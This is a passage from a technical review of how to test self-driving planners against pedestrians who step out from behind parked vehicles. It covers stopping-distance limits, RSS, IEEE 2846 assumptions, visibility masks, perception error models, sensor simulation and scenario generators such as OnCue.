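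Grip also affects the result, because it limits how hard the car can brake. Koç and colleagues set the hardest possible braking equal to the road's friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²), so braking at 8 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 0.8. If a wet road allowed only 5 m/s², the highest safe speed for the walking child and the wider gap would fall from 33 to 21 km/h. At 2 m/s² on snow, it would be 8 km/h. Better tyres can't help if the delay is longer than the window, because the car reaches the child before it starts to brake.

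A planner may fail to react even when it has enough time. Ma and colleagues tested planners on the same situations with windows of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. As the window grew from 1 to 3 seconds, the share of hidden cyclists hit by PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan challenge, fell from 59.1% to 5.5%. A learned planner called LatentDriver, however, hit more cyclists when it had more time. In 29 situations, it avoided the cyclist with the 1-second window but hit the same cyclist with the 3-second one. It was usually ahead of the reference car whose motion set the timing, so with the short window it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. In the matching 3-second tests, its median peak braking was zero. Avoiding a collision at a short window is therefore weak evidence that a planner reacts well. The comparison is also imperfect because shortening the window required making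 the cyclists move faster.

### Inevitable collisions and passive safety

Robotics has a general term for the situation of a car that can no longer stop, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually follows whatever path the robot takes. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. The set of these states grows sharply with speed. At walking pace it contains little more than the states in which the vehicle is already touching the wall.

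The definition covers both fixed and moving obstacles, whether or not the robot has detected them. A car passing the van at 50 km/h can therefore be in an inevitable collision state while its sensors show a clear road. Its planner can avoid that state only by allowing for a child it has not detected.

Ma and colleagues look for such cases by running their search again from the earlier moment when the hazard would have become visible if nothing had blocked the view. If only this second search finds a safe manoeuvre, they label the test Anticipatory. The label doesn't prove that the collision was inevitable once the hazard came into view, because the library might lack a manoeuvre that would have worked.

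A planner can learn to slow down in advance without learning to brake after a pedestrian appears, or the reverse. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models that plan a path from camera images and driving instructions. They inserted pedestrians behind parked vehicles in reconstructed street scenes. A car approaching at a set speed would reach the pedestrian 1.1 to 2.0 seconds after the pedestrian first became visible. After five rounds of training, the share of test scenarios without a predicted collision rose from 26% to 58% for AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for ReCogDrive. Both models had learned to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle, but their braking after the pedestrian emerged remained limited. Avoiding the running child in the table depends mainly on slowing down in advance. With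 a 2-second window, the car could stop after the pedestrian appears, but weak braking wastes some of that time.

Since no planner can rule out every collision, some researchers aim for a weaker guarantee called passive safety, which means the car will be stationary if a collision happens. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) describes earlier work that pursued this by avoiding "braking inevitable collision states", from which the car could not stop in time. In the van example, passive safety means assuming that a child is always about to step out and driving slower than v = 2a(W − t). Some planners, including Zhang and Fisac's own, calculate limits of this general kind while the car is moving.

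Zhang and Fisac call passive safety a weak guarantee, because other road users may still run into the stopped car. That objection is stronger for lorries than for pedestrians, since a lorry that hits a stationary car can kill its passengers, but a child who runs into one will probably only be bruised. For pedestrian safety, a bigger problem is how much the guarantee restricts the car's speed. With the running child and the narrower gap, the simplified formula gives no speed at which the car may pass.

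*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) points out that stopping for every possible collision can be inefficient, or even impossible when the sensors don't cover every direction. It therefore proposes a rule that makes the robot responsible only for obstacles within a certain range of directions. Under such a rule, a car might have to stop for a child ahead of it but not for one who runs into its rear door. Graubohm and colleagues similarly base their speed limit on frontal collisions, though they note that a person who runs into the side of a moving car can also be hurt.

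### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A different approach is to determine which collisions the car would be to blame for. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. It defines safe distances between road users and the "proper response", usually braking, that a car must make when a distance becomes unsafe. Under RSS, a car that always makes the proper response is not responsible for a collision.

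Ma and colleagues took their definition of exposure from RSS. RSS's ordinary rules apply from the moment of exposure. Before then, the car must assume that any hidden place could contain a road user moving at any possible speed, unless that would produce what RSS calls an unreasonable situation. A situation is unreasonable if, for example, the hidden road user's average speed between the start of the danger and the exposure lies outside set limits.

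Without this exception, a car could never pull out past a building, because a fast enough vehicle might always be coming from behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject assuming the worst case as "over defensive, non natural driving". They also apply the exception to a child behind a parked car, letting the driver assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut into the car's path. In the van example, this removes the limit on the car's speed before the child becomes visible. The car can pass at 50 km/h, and if the child runs out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS as long as it responds properly once she is visible.

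Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules. The proof is valid under that assumption but is of little use here, because a small child running after a ball doesn't follow the rules.

Other RSS documentation seems to require much more caution. Graubohm and colleagues cite two conditions under which a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who came out of an occluded area. The car must stop accelerating as soon as the pedestrian is visible, and its average speed from then until the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's. For a child walking at 5 km/h, the car would have to average less than 5 km/h. They conclude that RSS may require speeds below 10 km/h near occluded areas even before anyone appears, which they find hard to reconcile with RSS's rejection of defensive driving. They add that the RSS documents don't include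 the assumptions behind these conditions or the remaining risk.

### What counts as a reasonable assumption

The objection to all these methods is that the answer depends largely on what pedestrian speed someone considers reasonable. For the same street, car and formula, with g at 2.5 metres, the car can pass at the posted limit if we assume nobody will step out, at 33 km/h if we assume a walker, and at 2 km/h if we assume a runner.

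Koç and colleagues make this point more generally. They call a proof of safety "ill-defined" if it depends on limits to what other people can physically do, because those limits may be too conservative in some cases and unrepresentative in others. Their simulation draws pedestrian speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s. Combining that distribution with the formulas above gives the share of pedestrians for whom the car could stop, rather than a result for a single reasonable speed. The figures below use the wider gap and assume that each pedestrian steps out at the moment that would lead to a collision.

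| Car's speed | Share of pedestrians for whom it could stop |
|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 25% |
| 30 km/h | 48% |
| 20 km/h | 67% |
| 10 km/h | 89% |

This makes the choice easier to see, but someone still has to decide what share is acceptable. The distribution is also questionable, because people who dash out from behind vans are probably faster than pedestrians in general.

The standard IEEE 2846 sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated vehicles. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines a "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as one that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in each of several common driving situations. When a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, these quantities include her speed, how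 quickly she can change direction and her response time. A separate situation covers intersections where a building, tree or bus hides other road users.

The limits appear as symbols, such as a speed no greater than v_max, and the developer has to supply the numbers. IEEE's accompanying review of published research lists average speeds of 1.5 to 1.93 m/s for pedestrians at crossings, while the fastest jaywalker in one study reached 4.6 m/s. The highest running speed in the table is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. With the wider gap, the window is 1 second at 1.5 m/s, 0.33 seconds at 4.6 m/s and 0.12 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A developer could reasonably exclude the sprinter as too rare, but the jaywalker's speed is harder to dismiss because someone measured it in ordinary traffic.

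IEEE (2024) has since added guidance on choosing values for a given situation, updating them as the situation develops and checking them against what the safety model does. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived numerical limits from recorded traffic for four of the standard's situations, but left hidden road users for later work.

Measurements can show how often children run into the road at a given speed, but not how much delay to other traffic is justified to protect them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values in RSS, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Graubohm and colleagues also think individual developers aren't competent to make this decision, and call for a broad public debate. They found that even assumptions well short of the worst case led to "dramatically reduced speeds" past parked vehicles, slower than careful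 people usually drive.

One possible dividing line comes from German law, which lets drivers trust adults on the pavement not to run into the road. Graubohm and colleagues note that this trust doesn't extend to children, but a planner cannot determine whether a van is hiding an adult or a child.

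## Choosing a model of what the car perceives

The reaction window starts at exposure, so a test result depends on when the simulator counts the child as visible. A perceptual-limit model determines whether each road user is visible at every time step, before the simulator fills in the planner's object list. The model restricts or corrupts the planner's input to resemble what sensors would deliver.

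The simplest model of what the car perceives is a visibility mask, which removes road users whom the car could not see from its position. A perception error model also imitates a detector's mistakes about people in plain view. Sensor simulation produces artificial camera images and lidar readings, in which the car's own software has to find the people. A mask takes very little computation and sensor simulation takes a lot, but in a test that uses only a mask, the simulated car never overlooks anyone in clear view.

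### Visibility masks

A mask needs the position and size of every object and the position of the car's sensor. Ma and colleagues use one in OnCue, both to build hidden hazards and to filter what the tested planner receives. For each person, the program does the following.

1. It places the sensor 2.3 metres above the road and treats anyone more than 80 metres away as not visible.
2. It draws five straight lines, or rays, from the sensor to the person's bounding box, one to the centre and one to each corner.
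3. It checks whether anything blocks each ray. One clear ray is enough to make the person visible in that frame.
4. It repeats this every tenth of a second. When the person has been visible for three frames in a row, it records the first of the three as the exposure.

The 80-metre limit is roughly where tracks end in the recordings. Under the three-frame rule, a child who is only briefly visible through a gap between two vans doesn't count as exposed. The rule backdates the exposure, so it adds no delay. Testers who want to include the time a tracker needs to confirm a new object have to add it separately.

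Small choices in such a rule can change the result. Suppose the van's corner is 10 metres ahead of the sensor and 2 metres to the side, and a child half a metre wide walks out half a metre beyond it. Ignoring the car's own movement, the ray to her leading far corner clears the van when her centre is 2.4 metres from the sensor's path, while the ray to her centre clears it only at 2.1 metres. At walking speed, the difference is about 0.2 seconds. With braking at 8 m/s², that delay lowers the highest speed from which the car can stop by about 12 km/h. Some collisions that count as the planner's fault under the one-ray rule will therefore not count as its fault under a rule that requires a view of her centre.

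The sensor's height matters too. If a sensor is mounted 2.3 metres above the ground, a ray that just clears the roof of a parked car 1.5 metres high and 10 metres away is still 1.4 metres up one metre further on, so it would pass over a small child there, but the sensor could see an adult's head. A mask that works from a flat overhead map would hide both.

The hardest input to obtain is the shape of everything that isn't a road user, such as walls and hedges. Tracks of vehicles and people don't include these, so Ma and colleagues treat most ground away from the road as opaque. They count roads, lanes, crossings and the recorded positions of road users as open, along with a 4-metre margin around them. They also count as open the lines along which the recording car tracked somebody. This is a sensible guess, but it can be wrong in both directions. A girl running across an open lawn may count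 as hidden until she is 4 metres from the road, while a hedge beside the kerb may count as transparent.

Even a perfect mask describes only geometry. When the first ray reaches the child, the car sees only a thin strip of her sleeve, and a detector may need much more than that. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, studied a lidar-based system that found 94% of labelled vehicles but only 78% of pedestrians and 62% of cyclists. Some of the people it missed were probably well hidden, but a mask would have included anyone a single ray could reach. The planner's own software can also discard a visible person. In Ma and colleagues' tests, LatentDriver received only road users inside an area of 80 by 20 metres.

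A mask can also be too strict, because it removes a pedestrian as soon as she walks behind a lorry. If the planner normally relies on a tracker to keep estimating her position while she is hidden, the tester should apply the mask before the tracker.

### Perception error models

A perception error model replaces the detector with a probability distribution. Let *S* be the true scene, *M* the map and *B̂* the list of objects that the detector would output. The model is an estimate of

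P(B̂ | S, M)

and each draw from it gives the planner one flawed list. In some draws the child is missing, in others she is a metre from her true position, and in a few there may be a second child who doesn't exist.

To fit the model, a developer needs recordings with both raw sensor data and reliable labels. The developer runs the real detector on the sensor data, pairs its detections with the labelled objects, and measures the differences. Unpaired objects are misses, and unpaired detections are false alarms.

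Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, did this for the perception software in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, using the nuScenes recordings. They sorted labelled objects by how much of each was visible and by its position around the car, in cells 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide. For every combination they estimated seven numbers. Five describe the errors in measured distance and direction. The other two are the chance that the detector finds an object it found in the previous frame, and the chance that it finds one it had just missed. They estimated both chances by counting. For example, if the detector missed objects 100 times in a cell and found them in the next frame 30 of those times, the chance of finding a just-missed object there is 30%. For cells with few examples, they drew on neighbouring cells.

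These models give a child completely hidden behind the van the same detection probability as one who is a third visible, because the lowest visibility band in nuScenes runs from 0 to 40%. The simulated car will therefore sometimes detect the hidden child through the van. A tester can prevent this by applying a visibility mask first and using the error model only for people the mask marks as visible.

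### Misses that last

Piazzoni and colleagues linked each frame to the previous one because a long miss is more dangerous than several short ones. Suppose a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 20% of frames, and the car has ten frames, or one second, in which to react. If the misses are independent, the chance that she stays undetected throughout is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. A planner tested with this kind of noise will hardly ever face a pedestrian who stays missing, however many runs the tester pays for.

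Now suppose that a detector that has just missed her has a 90% chance of missing her again. The overall miss rate is still 20% if the detector loses a pedestrian it has already found in 2.5% of frames. The chance of ten misses in a row becomes

0.2 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.08

or about one in thirteen. If a miss always lasts the whole second, perhaps because her coat is the same colour as the van, the chance is 20%. All these detectors have the same miss rate on an ordinary scorecard.

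Even 8% is too low for a child who steps out from cover. The detector could not detect her while she was hidden, so the calculation should start from a miss. The chance that she stays undetected for ten visible frames is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Real detectors can miss an object for many seconds. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle in the car's own lane that one detection system missed for about 16 seconds. It also reports a phantom object that lasted 19 seconds.

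A tester who borrows a fitted model should check its time step. The nuScenes labels come twice a second, so transition probabilities fitted to them describe half-second steps. If a simulator used the same probabilities but sampled the model ten times a second, runs of misses would last about a fifth as long as they should.

Piazzoni and colleagues put their perception error models into a simulator with Apollo's planner and had a pedestrian walk out in front of the car. They ran the scene 500 times for each of three sensor sets. With the error model for a single front camera, the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With the models for lidar alone and for all the sensors together, it never did. The camera-based system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its estimates of her position were so far off that the planner did not predict a collision. A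 tester who modelled only missed detections would not have found this problem. The result applies to one detector with one camera, so it isn't evidence about camera-based cars in general.

### Does the planner behave as it would with the real detector?

Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves the same way with it as with the real perception system. They add that properly checking a model fitted to real data would require physical tests. Wong and colleagues, most of them at Uber's self-driving division, had already made a simpler check. They compared the plans a planner made from the real outputs of a perception and prediction system with the plans it made from simulated outputs.

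Wong and colleagues tried five models, from perfect inputs to a neural network that takes in the whole scene, including the map and the areas hidden from the sensor. One of the five, simple random noise, shifted and resized each box and deleted boxes at the detector's average miss rate. The table gives results for PLT, a planner that learned from human driving. The last column is calculated from two scores they published.

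| Planner's input | Distance from the real plan after 3 seconds | Real collisions reproduced | False collisions for every 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.5 cm | 58% | 10 |
| Simple random noise | 15.9 cm | 93% | 169 |
| Whole-scene network | 5.6 cm | 74% | 14 |

A collision counts as "real" here if the plan made from the real system's outputs hits something. Perfect inputs failed to reproduce four in ten of these collisions. Random noise reproduced nearly all of them, but only because it caused collisions everywhere, and its plans were further from the real ones than those made with perfect inputs. Adding noise therefore doesn't automatically make a test more realistic. The whole-scene network produced plans closer to the real ones than perfect inputs did and reproduced more of the real collisions, though it still missed a quarter of them.

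Wong and colleagues report a similar pattern for a simple car-following planner, for which the network also reproduced 74%. But their figures for that planner with perfect inputs can't all be right, because one score is higher than its definition allows.

Surprisingly, giving the network a map of hidden areas did not improve its score for imitating pedestrian detections, which was 64.0 without the map and 63.8 with it. Adding the street map raised the score to 68.6. The network may have been able to use the positions of the other road users to work out who was hidden.

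### EMPERROR: searching for a damaging error

Random draws show what usually happens. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) builds a more detailed error model and searches it for the worst cases, to find out whether any realistic error would make a planner crash.

The model has one slot for each real object, which starts with the object's true state, and 128 spare slots that can become false detections. An encoder network takes in all the slots and the map. For each slot it outputs a normal distribution over 32 latent variables, hidden numbers that stand for the different mistakes the detector might make there. A decoder network turns one draw of these numbers, *Z*, into detected boxes with confidence scores. The program drops boxes that score below 0.2, so a pedestrian whose score falls that low becomes a miss. Averaging over all possible values of *Z* gives the distribution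 that an error model needs:

P(B̂ | S, M) = ∫ P(B̂ | S, M, Z) P(Z | S, M) dZ

During training, a second encoder also receives the real detector's output and estimates which latent values would explain it. The decoder learns to reproduce that output, and the first encoder learns to produce distributions close to the second's. The second encoder is not needed at test time.

Because the slots exchange information, the model can produce errors that involve several objects. It can report one car twice at different distances, a common fault in camera-based detectors, or report every car in a parked row as rotated by the same angle. The models of Piazzoni and colleagues treat each object separately and produce no false detections.

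Hanselmann and colleagues fitted a version of EMPERROR to each of three camera-based detectors. DETR3D uses only the current images, while BEVFormer and StreamPETR also use information from earlier ones. Compared with the best simpler model, EMPERROR reduced the mismatch in detection precision by 26%, 32% and 15% respectively. It also reproduced errors in position and speed better, though a simpler model was slightly better at reproducing orientation errors for two of the detectors.

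The search starts from the most typical errors for a scene and adjusts the latent variables in small steps, up to 100 times, in the direction that brings the planned path closer to another road user. Each variable must stay within a set number of standard deviations of its typical value, and the search also penalises unlikely combinations. After each step, the program checks whether the path hits anything. It makes up to five attempts per scene, choosing a different road user each time.

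The tested planner was trained on human driving, with the same detector's output as its input, so its training data already included that detector's ordinary mistakes. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planner's path hit something within three seconds. The search results use a limit of three standard deviations.

| Detector | With the real detector | With the model's typical errors | After the search | Relative increase from typical errors |
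|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 5.88% | 65% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 6.20% | 85% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 6.28% | 75% |

Hanselmann and colleagues say the search raised the collision rate "by up to 85%". This is a relative increase. For BEVFormer, the rate rose by 2.8 percentage points, from 3.36% with the model's own typical output to 6.20%. Compared with the real detector's 3.20%, the relative increase would be 94%. With a limit of one standard deviation, the relative increases were between 20% and 33%.

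The 6.20% is the share of scenes in which a collision either happened anyway or followed from an error that the search could find, not a forecast of how often the planner would crash. Hanselmann and colleagues defend the errors as plausible because, measured one by one, they were no larger than DETR3D's real ones. That is good evidence that the errors weren't absurd, but a combination of ordinary errors can still be very rare.

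The test was also open-loop. The search changes the input at one moment, and the model doesn't link that moment's errors to the next. On the road, the planner would receive a new list a fraction of a second later and could often correct itself, unless the error lasted. The collisions involve objects of every kind, and the most typical failures were sudden braking or acceleration, including in stationary traffic, so we can learn little about hidden pedestrians from the figures. They do show that a planner can be sensitive to errors of a size its detector routinely makes.

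### Simulated cameras and lidar

Masks and error models edit an object list. An end-to-end planner may not have one, so a tester has to give it simulated images. With sensor simulation, the tester also doesn't have to list every type of error in advance, because the errors come from the real detector.

Li and colleagues built AETHER for this purpose. It represents reconstructed streets as many small, soft-edged blobs called Gaussians. At each step, AETHER renders the camera images and lidar readings from the car's current position and passes them to the unmodified driving software. It then moves the car along the planned path and updates everybody else's position. AETHER renders both kinds of sensor data from the same geometry, so the van hides the child from the cameras and the lidar consistently.

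The images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recording car's path, because no camera recorded the street from those positions. A separate network repairs blur and holes. Without the repairs, the collision outcome changed in 10% of episodes for the planner UniAD and 15% for TransFuser, although some of that is ordinary variation between runs.

If a simulated car hits a child, the tester needs to know whether a poor image caused the miss. AETHER therefore measures how well the planner's own detector works at various distances from the recorded path. It divides the detection score away from the path by the score for rendered images on it:

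retention = score away from the path / score on the path

A step counts as trusted if retention is at least 90% and the car points within 10 degrees of the recorded direction. UniAD retained at least 94% of its score up to 3 metres to the side, so its limit was 3 metres. Another planner, VAD, retained 96% at 2 metres but 88% at 3, so its limit was 2 metres.

Both numbers in this ratio come from rendered images, so a high value doesn't mean that the detector works as well on them as on real images. Li and colleagues measured that gap separately, on the recorded path. UniAD's detection score fell from 0.380 on real images to 0.265 on rendered ones, a drop of 30%. VAD's fell from 0.202 to 0.170, or 16%. UniAD's plans also differed by an average of 0.41 metres between real and rendered images, a large difference when the car is passing a van with a metre to spare. These were the best results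 of any simulator in the comparison, but a "trusted" miss may still be one that only the simulated car would make.

The check covers only detection. When UniAD started 3 metres to the side, its driving score fell from 0.52 to 0.25, even though its detection had held up. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of its perception may have got worse. Driving from that far out of position may also be harder.

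Across the four planners Li and colleagues tested, 78% of steps were trusted, and 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened in a trusted step. The study reports the remaining collisions separately, which is good practice. Two of the planners had no limit of their own and used UniAD's, so their percentages are less reliable.

In 2020, Wong and colleagues rejected sensor simulation as resource-intensive and too unlike real data. AETHER weakens the first objection, since it runs at interactive speed and adding lidar to a reconstructed scene takes about 14 minutes of computation. But someone still has to reconstruct every street, and AETHER doesn't yet simulate weather. An error model needs far fewer resources, and EMPERROR processes about 190 scenes a second on an old graphics card. On realism, Piazzoni and colleagues point out that a simulated sensor can also cause false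 detections, and that checking whether these are realistic requires studying the real detector's errors anyway.

### Deciding which errors matter

A detector makes many mistakes on an ordinary drive, and most are harmless. For example, if it misses a man sitting on a bench, the planner does the same thing it would have done if the detector had seen him. A tester who knows which mistakes affect the car's driving can focus on modelling those accurately.

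Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, judge an error by comparing two versions of the scene. One is the scene the car perceived and the other is a plausible corrected version, for example with a missing pedestrian put back. For each, they predict how the next few seconds could go and give every outcome a cost, such as how close the car comes to hitting someone. If *A* is the cost in the perceived scene, *B* the cost in the corrected one and *θ* the highest acceptable cost, the relative risk is

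P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

This is the chance that the plan is dangerous in the corrected scene, given that it looked safe in the perceived one. It is close to zero for the man on the bench. The method is meant to run in the car, where the corrected scene comes from disagreements, such as a radar detection that the cameras did not confirm. When a van hides a child from every sensor, there is no disagreement, so the method can't correct the scene. A tester can, because the simulator holds the true scene.

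Kaul and colleagues use the effort needed to avoid a collision. For a missed object, their measure is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. If the object is standing still at distance *R*, the car's speed is *v* and its response delay is *t*, the braking needed is

a = v² / (2(R − vt))

which is the usual stopping-distance formula rearranged. Take a car at 50 km/h with the 0.3-second delay that Kaul and colleagues assume, and a woman standing in its lane. If the detector misses her until she is 40 metres away, the score is 2.7 m/s², which is ordinary braking. If it misses her until 20 metres, the score is 6.1 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

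For a phantom object, Kaul and colleagues instead multiply the average braking it would require by its duration. The 19-second phantom scored 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h of needless slowing. The vehicle that went undetected for 16 seconds had a peak score of only 2.4 m/s², because both it and the car slowed to a stop. A long miss is therefore more dangerous than a short one only if the car gets closer to the missed object in the meantime.

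In two large datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors scored below the levels that Kaul and colleagues chose as critical. The share depends on those levels, but the result suggests that a tester can set most errors aside. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out errors to study, and say the scores can't replace closed-loop tests.

These scores are the same for every planner. To find out what matters to a particular one, a tester can insert objects that aren't there. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, place a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the road and record whether the planner's action changes. If *π*(*S*) is the planner's action in scene *S*, the sensitive places are

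{x : π(S ∪ {oₓ}) ≠ π(S)}

where oₓ is an object with position and motion x. For a simple braking controller, they form a corridor ahead of the car that gets longer as the car speeds up. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, there are none, because another object can't make it brake harder.

Pham Cong and colleagues use this to decide which parts of a camera image the car should examine in high resolution. Using about a quarter of the pixels, the car chose the same action on about 98% of frames as it would have after examining the whole image. This supports the idea that a planner's action usually depends on a small part of the scene.

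The method has some gaps when used for testing. Its hypothetical object has a fixed size and approaches at a fixed speed, so it may not reveal where a running child would matter. The method also inserts objects one at a time, so it can miss cases where two people would change the action only if both were present. To test the effect of phantoms, the tester instead has to remove detections and check whether the action changes.

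A more serious problem is that probing shows what the planner reacts to, which may not be what it should react to. If a planner ignores a woman standing in its lane 20 metres ahead, probing marks that spot as unimportant, and a tester who uses only probing might decide that the detector needn't be accurate there. The braking formula gives 6.1 m/s² for the same spot, so a tester who uses both methods will notice the conflict and find the fault in the planner.

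### Matching the model to the question

| Model | What it needs | What it can answer | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility mask | Shapes and positions of objects, and the sensor's position; very cheap | Did the planner use information about someone the car couldn't see? Does it slow down before it reaches the van? | How does it handle missed, misplaced or phantom people in plain view? |
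| Perception error model with random draws | The true scene, and labelled recordings processed by the detector; cheap once fitted | How often do the detector's usual errors lead to a collision? | How would an end-to-end planner respond to the images? |
| Mask followed by an error model with lasting misses | Both of the above | Can the planner cope when a child steps out and the detector is slow to find her? | Would the detector really be that slow with this child, in this light? |
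| Error model with a search for the worst case | A fitted model and many planner runs per scene; EMPERROR's method also needs a planner it can differentiate | Is there a plausible error that makes this planner crash? | How often would that error happen? |
| Sensor simulation | A reconstructed street and the complete driving software; expensive | Does the whole system find the child and avoid her? | Would it also have missed her in a real image? |

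## Creating pedestrians who step out from hiding

A visibility mask has nothing to remove unless someone is hidden from the car, and recorded driving rarely includes a hidden person who would make a useful test. Ma and colleagues replayed 33,648 short recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic logs. In 18.3% of them, a road user whom the car couldn't see was in a position to reach its path, but none of these produced an encounter that would serve as a test. When a simulated car drove the same routes, three did. Those three left the car 4.0, 4.7 and 6.7 seconds between exposure and contact, whereas a car at 50 km/h needs only about 1.4 seconds to stop. Replay also fixes the timing, so testers can't shorten the 4.0-second encounter to 1 second. To test a pedestrian stepping out at the last moment, they have to create one.

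### Hiding place, speed and timing

The tester first needs something for the pedestrian to hide behind. Ma and colleagues use what is already in the recording, such as parked cars, vehicles stopped near the central reservation and gaps in a queue. Luo and colleagues instead insert a parked vehicle into a reconstructed street. The vehicle must be at least as tall as the pedestrian and hide her for at least 0.7 seconds. When she comes out, she must be at least 50 pixels tall in the camera image, so that a model doesn't fail just because she is too small to detect.

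The pedestrian can start from rest or already be moving. A child who has been running behind the van comes into view at full speed. A child who was standing at the van's corner comes into view slowly and is still speeding up, so a predictor that assumes constant speed will overestimate how long she takes to reach the lane.

The pedestrian's speed and the car's speed together determine whether a test is fair. In an example from *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), a pedestrian next to another vehicle crosses at 1.5 to 6 m/s in front of a car travelling at 10 to 30 m/s. When she is directly in front of the car, it is 1.4 seconds away. If the car first detects her at that moment, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop in time only from about 14 m/s (52 km/h) or less. The car's speed in the test can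 be as high as 30 m/s (108 km/h), so in some combinations it cannot stop in time unless it detects her earlier.

Luo and colleagues set the timing by working backwards. They imagine a car that has already slowed to *v* = 4 m/s, or 14 km/h, and choose how many seconds *d* it should be from the pedestrian's path when she appears. If her path crosses the car's route at position *u*_c and the car has length *L*, the car's centre must then be at

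u = u_c − L/2 − vd

If the pedestrian walks a distance *ℓ* at speed *v*_p before coming into view, she has to start walking *ℓ*/*v*_p seconds before she appears. In their closed-loop tests, she starts when the tested car reaches a fixed position, whatever the car's speed.

Suppose *d* is 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian needs 0.7 seconds to come into view, and the imagined car holds 4 m/s throughout. She sets off when the front bumper is 8.8 metres from her path. A car that does not slow for the parked vehicle and passes that position at 8 m/s is 3.2 metres from her path when she appears, which leaves 0.4 seconds. It will either hit her or get past before she reaches the lane. The 1.5-second label is therefore accurate only for a car that slowed down in advance.

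Each of the two evaluation sets has 160 adults and 40 children, and the child models are 1.1 to 1.4 metres tall. Walking speeds range from 1.27 to 2.80 m/s. The median in the final test set is 2.80 m/s, so at least half of its "walking" pedestrians move as fast as the running child in the earlier calculations. The adults use walking poses taken from recorded pedestrians, which may mislead a camera-based model at that speed.

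Every scene also has a version with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. Luo and colleagues left these empty scenes out of the training data for ReCogDrive, one of their camera-based driving models. Its collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but its progress in the empty scenes fell from 67% of the expert driver's to 22%. The model had learned to brake for parked vehicles in general, which would have improved its score on a test set with a pedestrian behind every van.

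### OnCue: working backwards from the contact

OnCue, the generator built by Ma and colleagues, controls when the pedestrian becomes visible in recorded traffic and when she would be hit.

1. A reference car drives the recorded route in simulation. It follows a standard car-following rule and responds to the recorded traffic, but not to the pedestrian whom the program is about to add.
2. The tester chooses a contact point on the car's path and a reaction window, say 1.5 seconds. If the reference car reaches that point 5.0 seconds into the recording, contact is due at 5.0 seconds and exposure at 3.5.
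3. The program calculates what the reference car can see at 3.5 seconds, using its ray-based visibility rule. The first visible point on the pedestrian's route becomes the exposure point.
4. The program finds a hidden start from which she can pass both points on time. A moving pedestrian starts at a speed typical of recorded pedestrians and changes it steadily. A standing one waits up to 2 metres behind the hiding place and sets off at a calculated moment.
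5. A neural network trained on 484,710 recorded scenes proposes 64 trajectories. Its input includes the two points with their times, the map and the surrounding traffic.
6. The program checks the proposals in order of the network's preference. The pedestrian must stay hidden for at least half a second, come into view before contact, and keep the window within 0.2 seconds of the request. Her speed must also be humanly possible, with limits based on measurements of sprinters, including Usain Bolt. Among the proposals that pass, the program prefers the one with the fewest lesser faults, such as a near miss with recorded traffic.

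The program controls the times of both exposure and contact because the window between them can be the right length even when the encounter is wrong. If both come half a second late, the window is unchanged, but a cyclist who should have been beside the car may have already passed, leaving room to swerve that the tester didn't intend.

Geometry links the pedestrian's speed to the time between exposure and contact, so a tester cannot choose the two independently. By the earlier formula, she covers about *g*(1 + *s*/*D*) − *h* in that window, where *D* is the distance from the sensor to the van's corner at exposure. With a shorter window, the car is closer to the corner at exposure and sees further behind the van, so she has further to go in less time. Suppose a reference car travels at 36 km/h, *g* is 2 metres, *h* is 1 metre, the contact point is 1 metre beyond the corner, and the distance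 from sensor to bumper is ignored. The pedestrian must then shuffle at 0.55 m/s for a 2-second window, walk at 1.2 m/s for a 1-second window, or run at 3 m/s for a half-second window.

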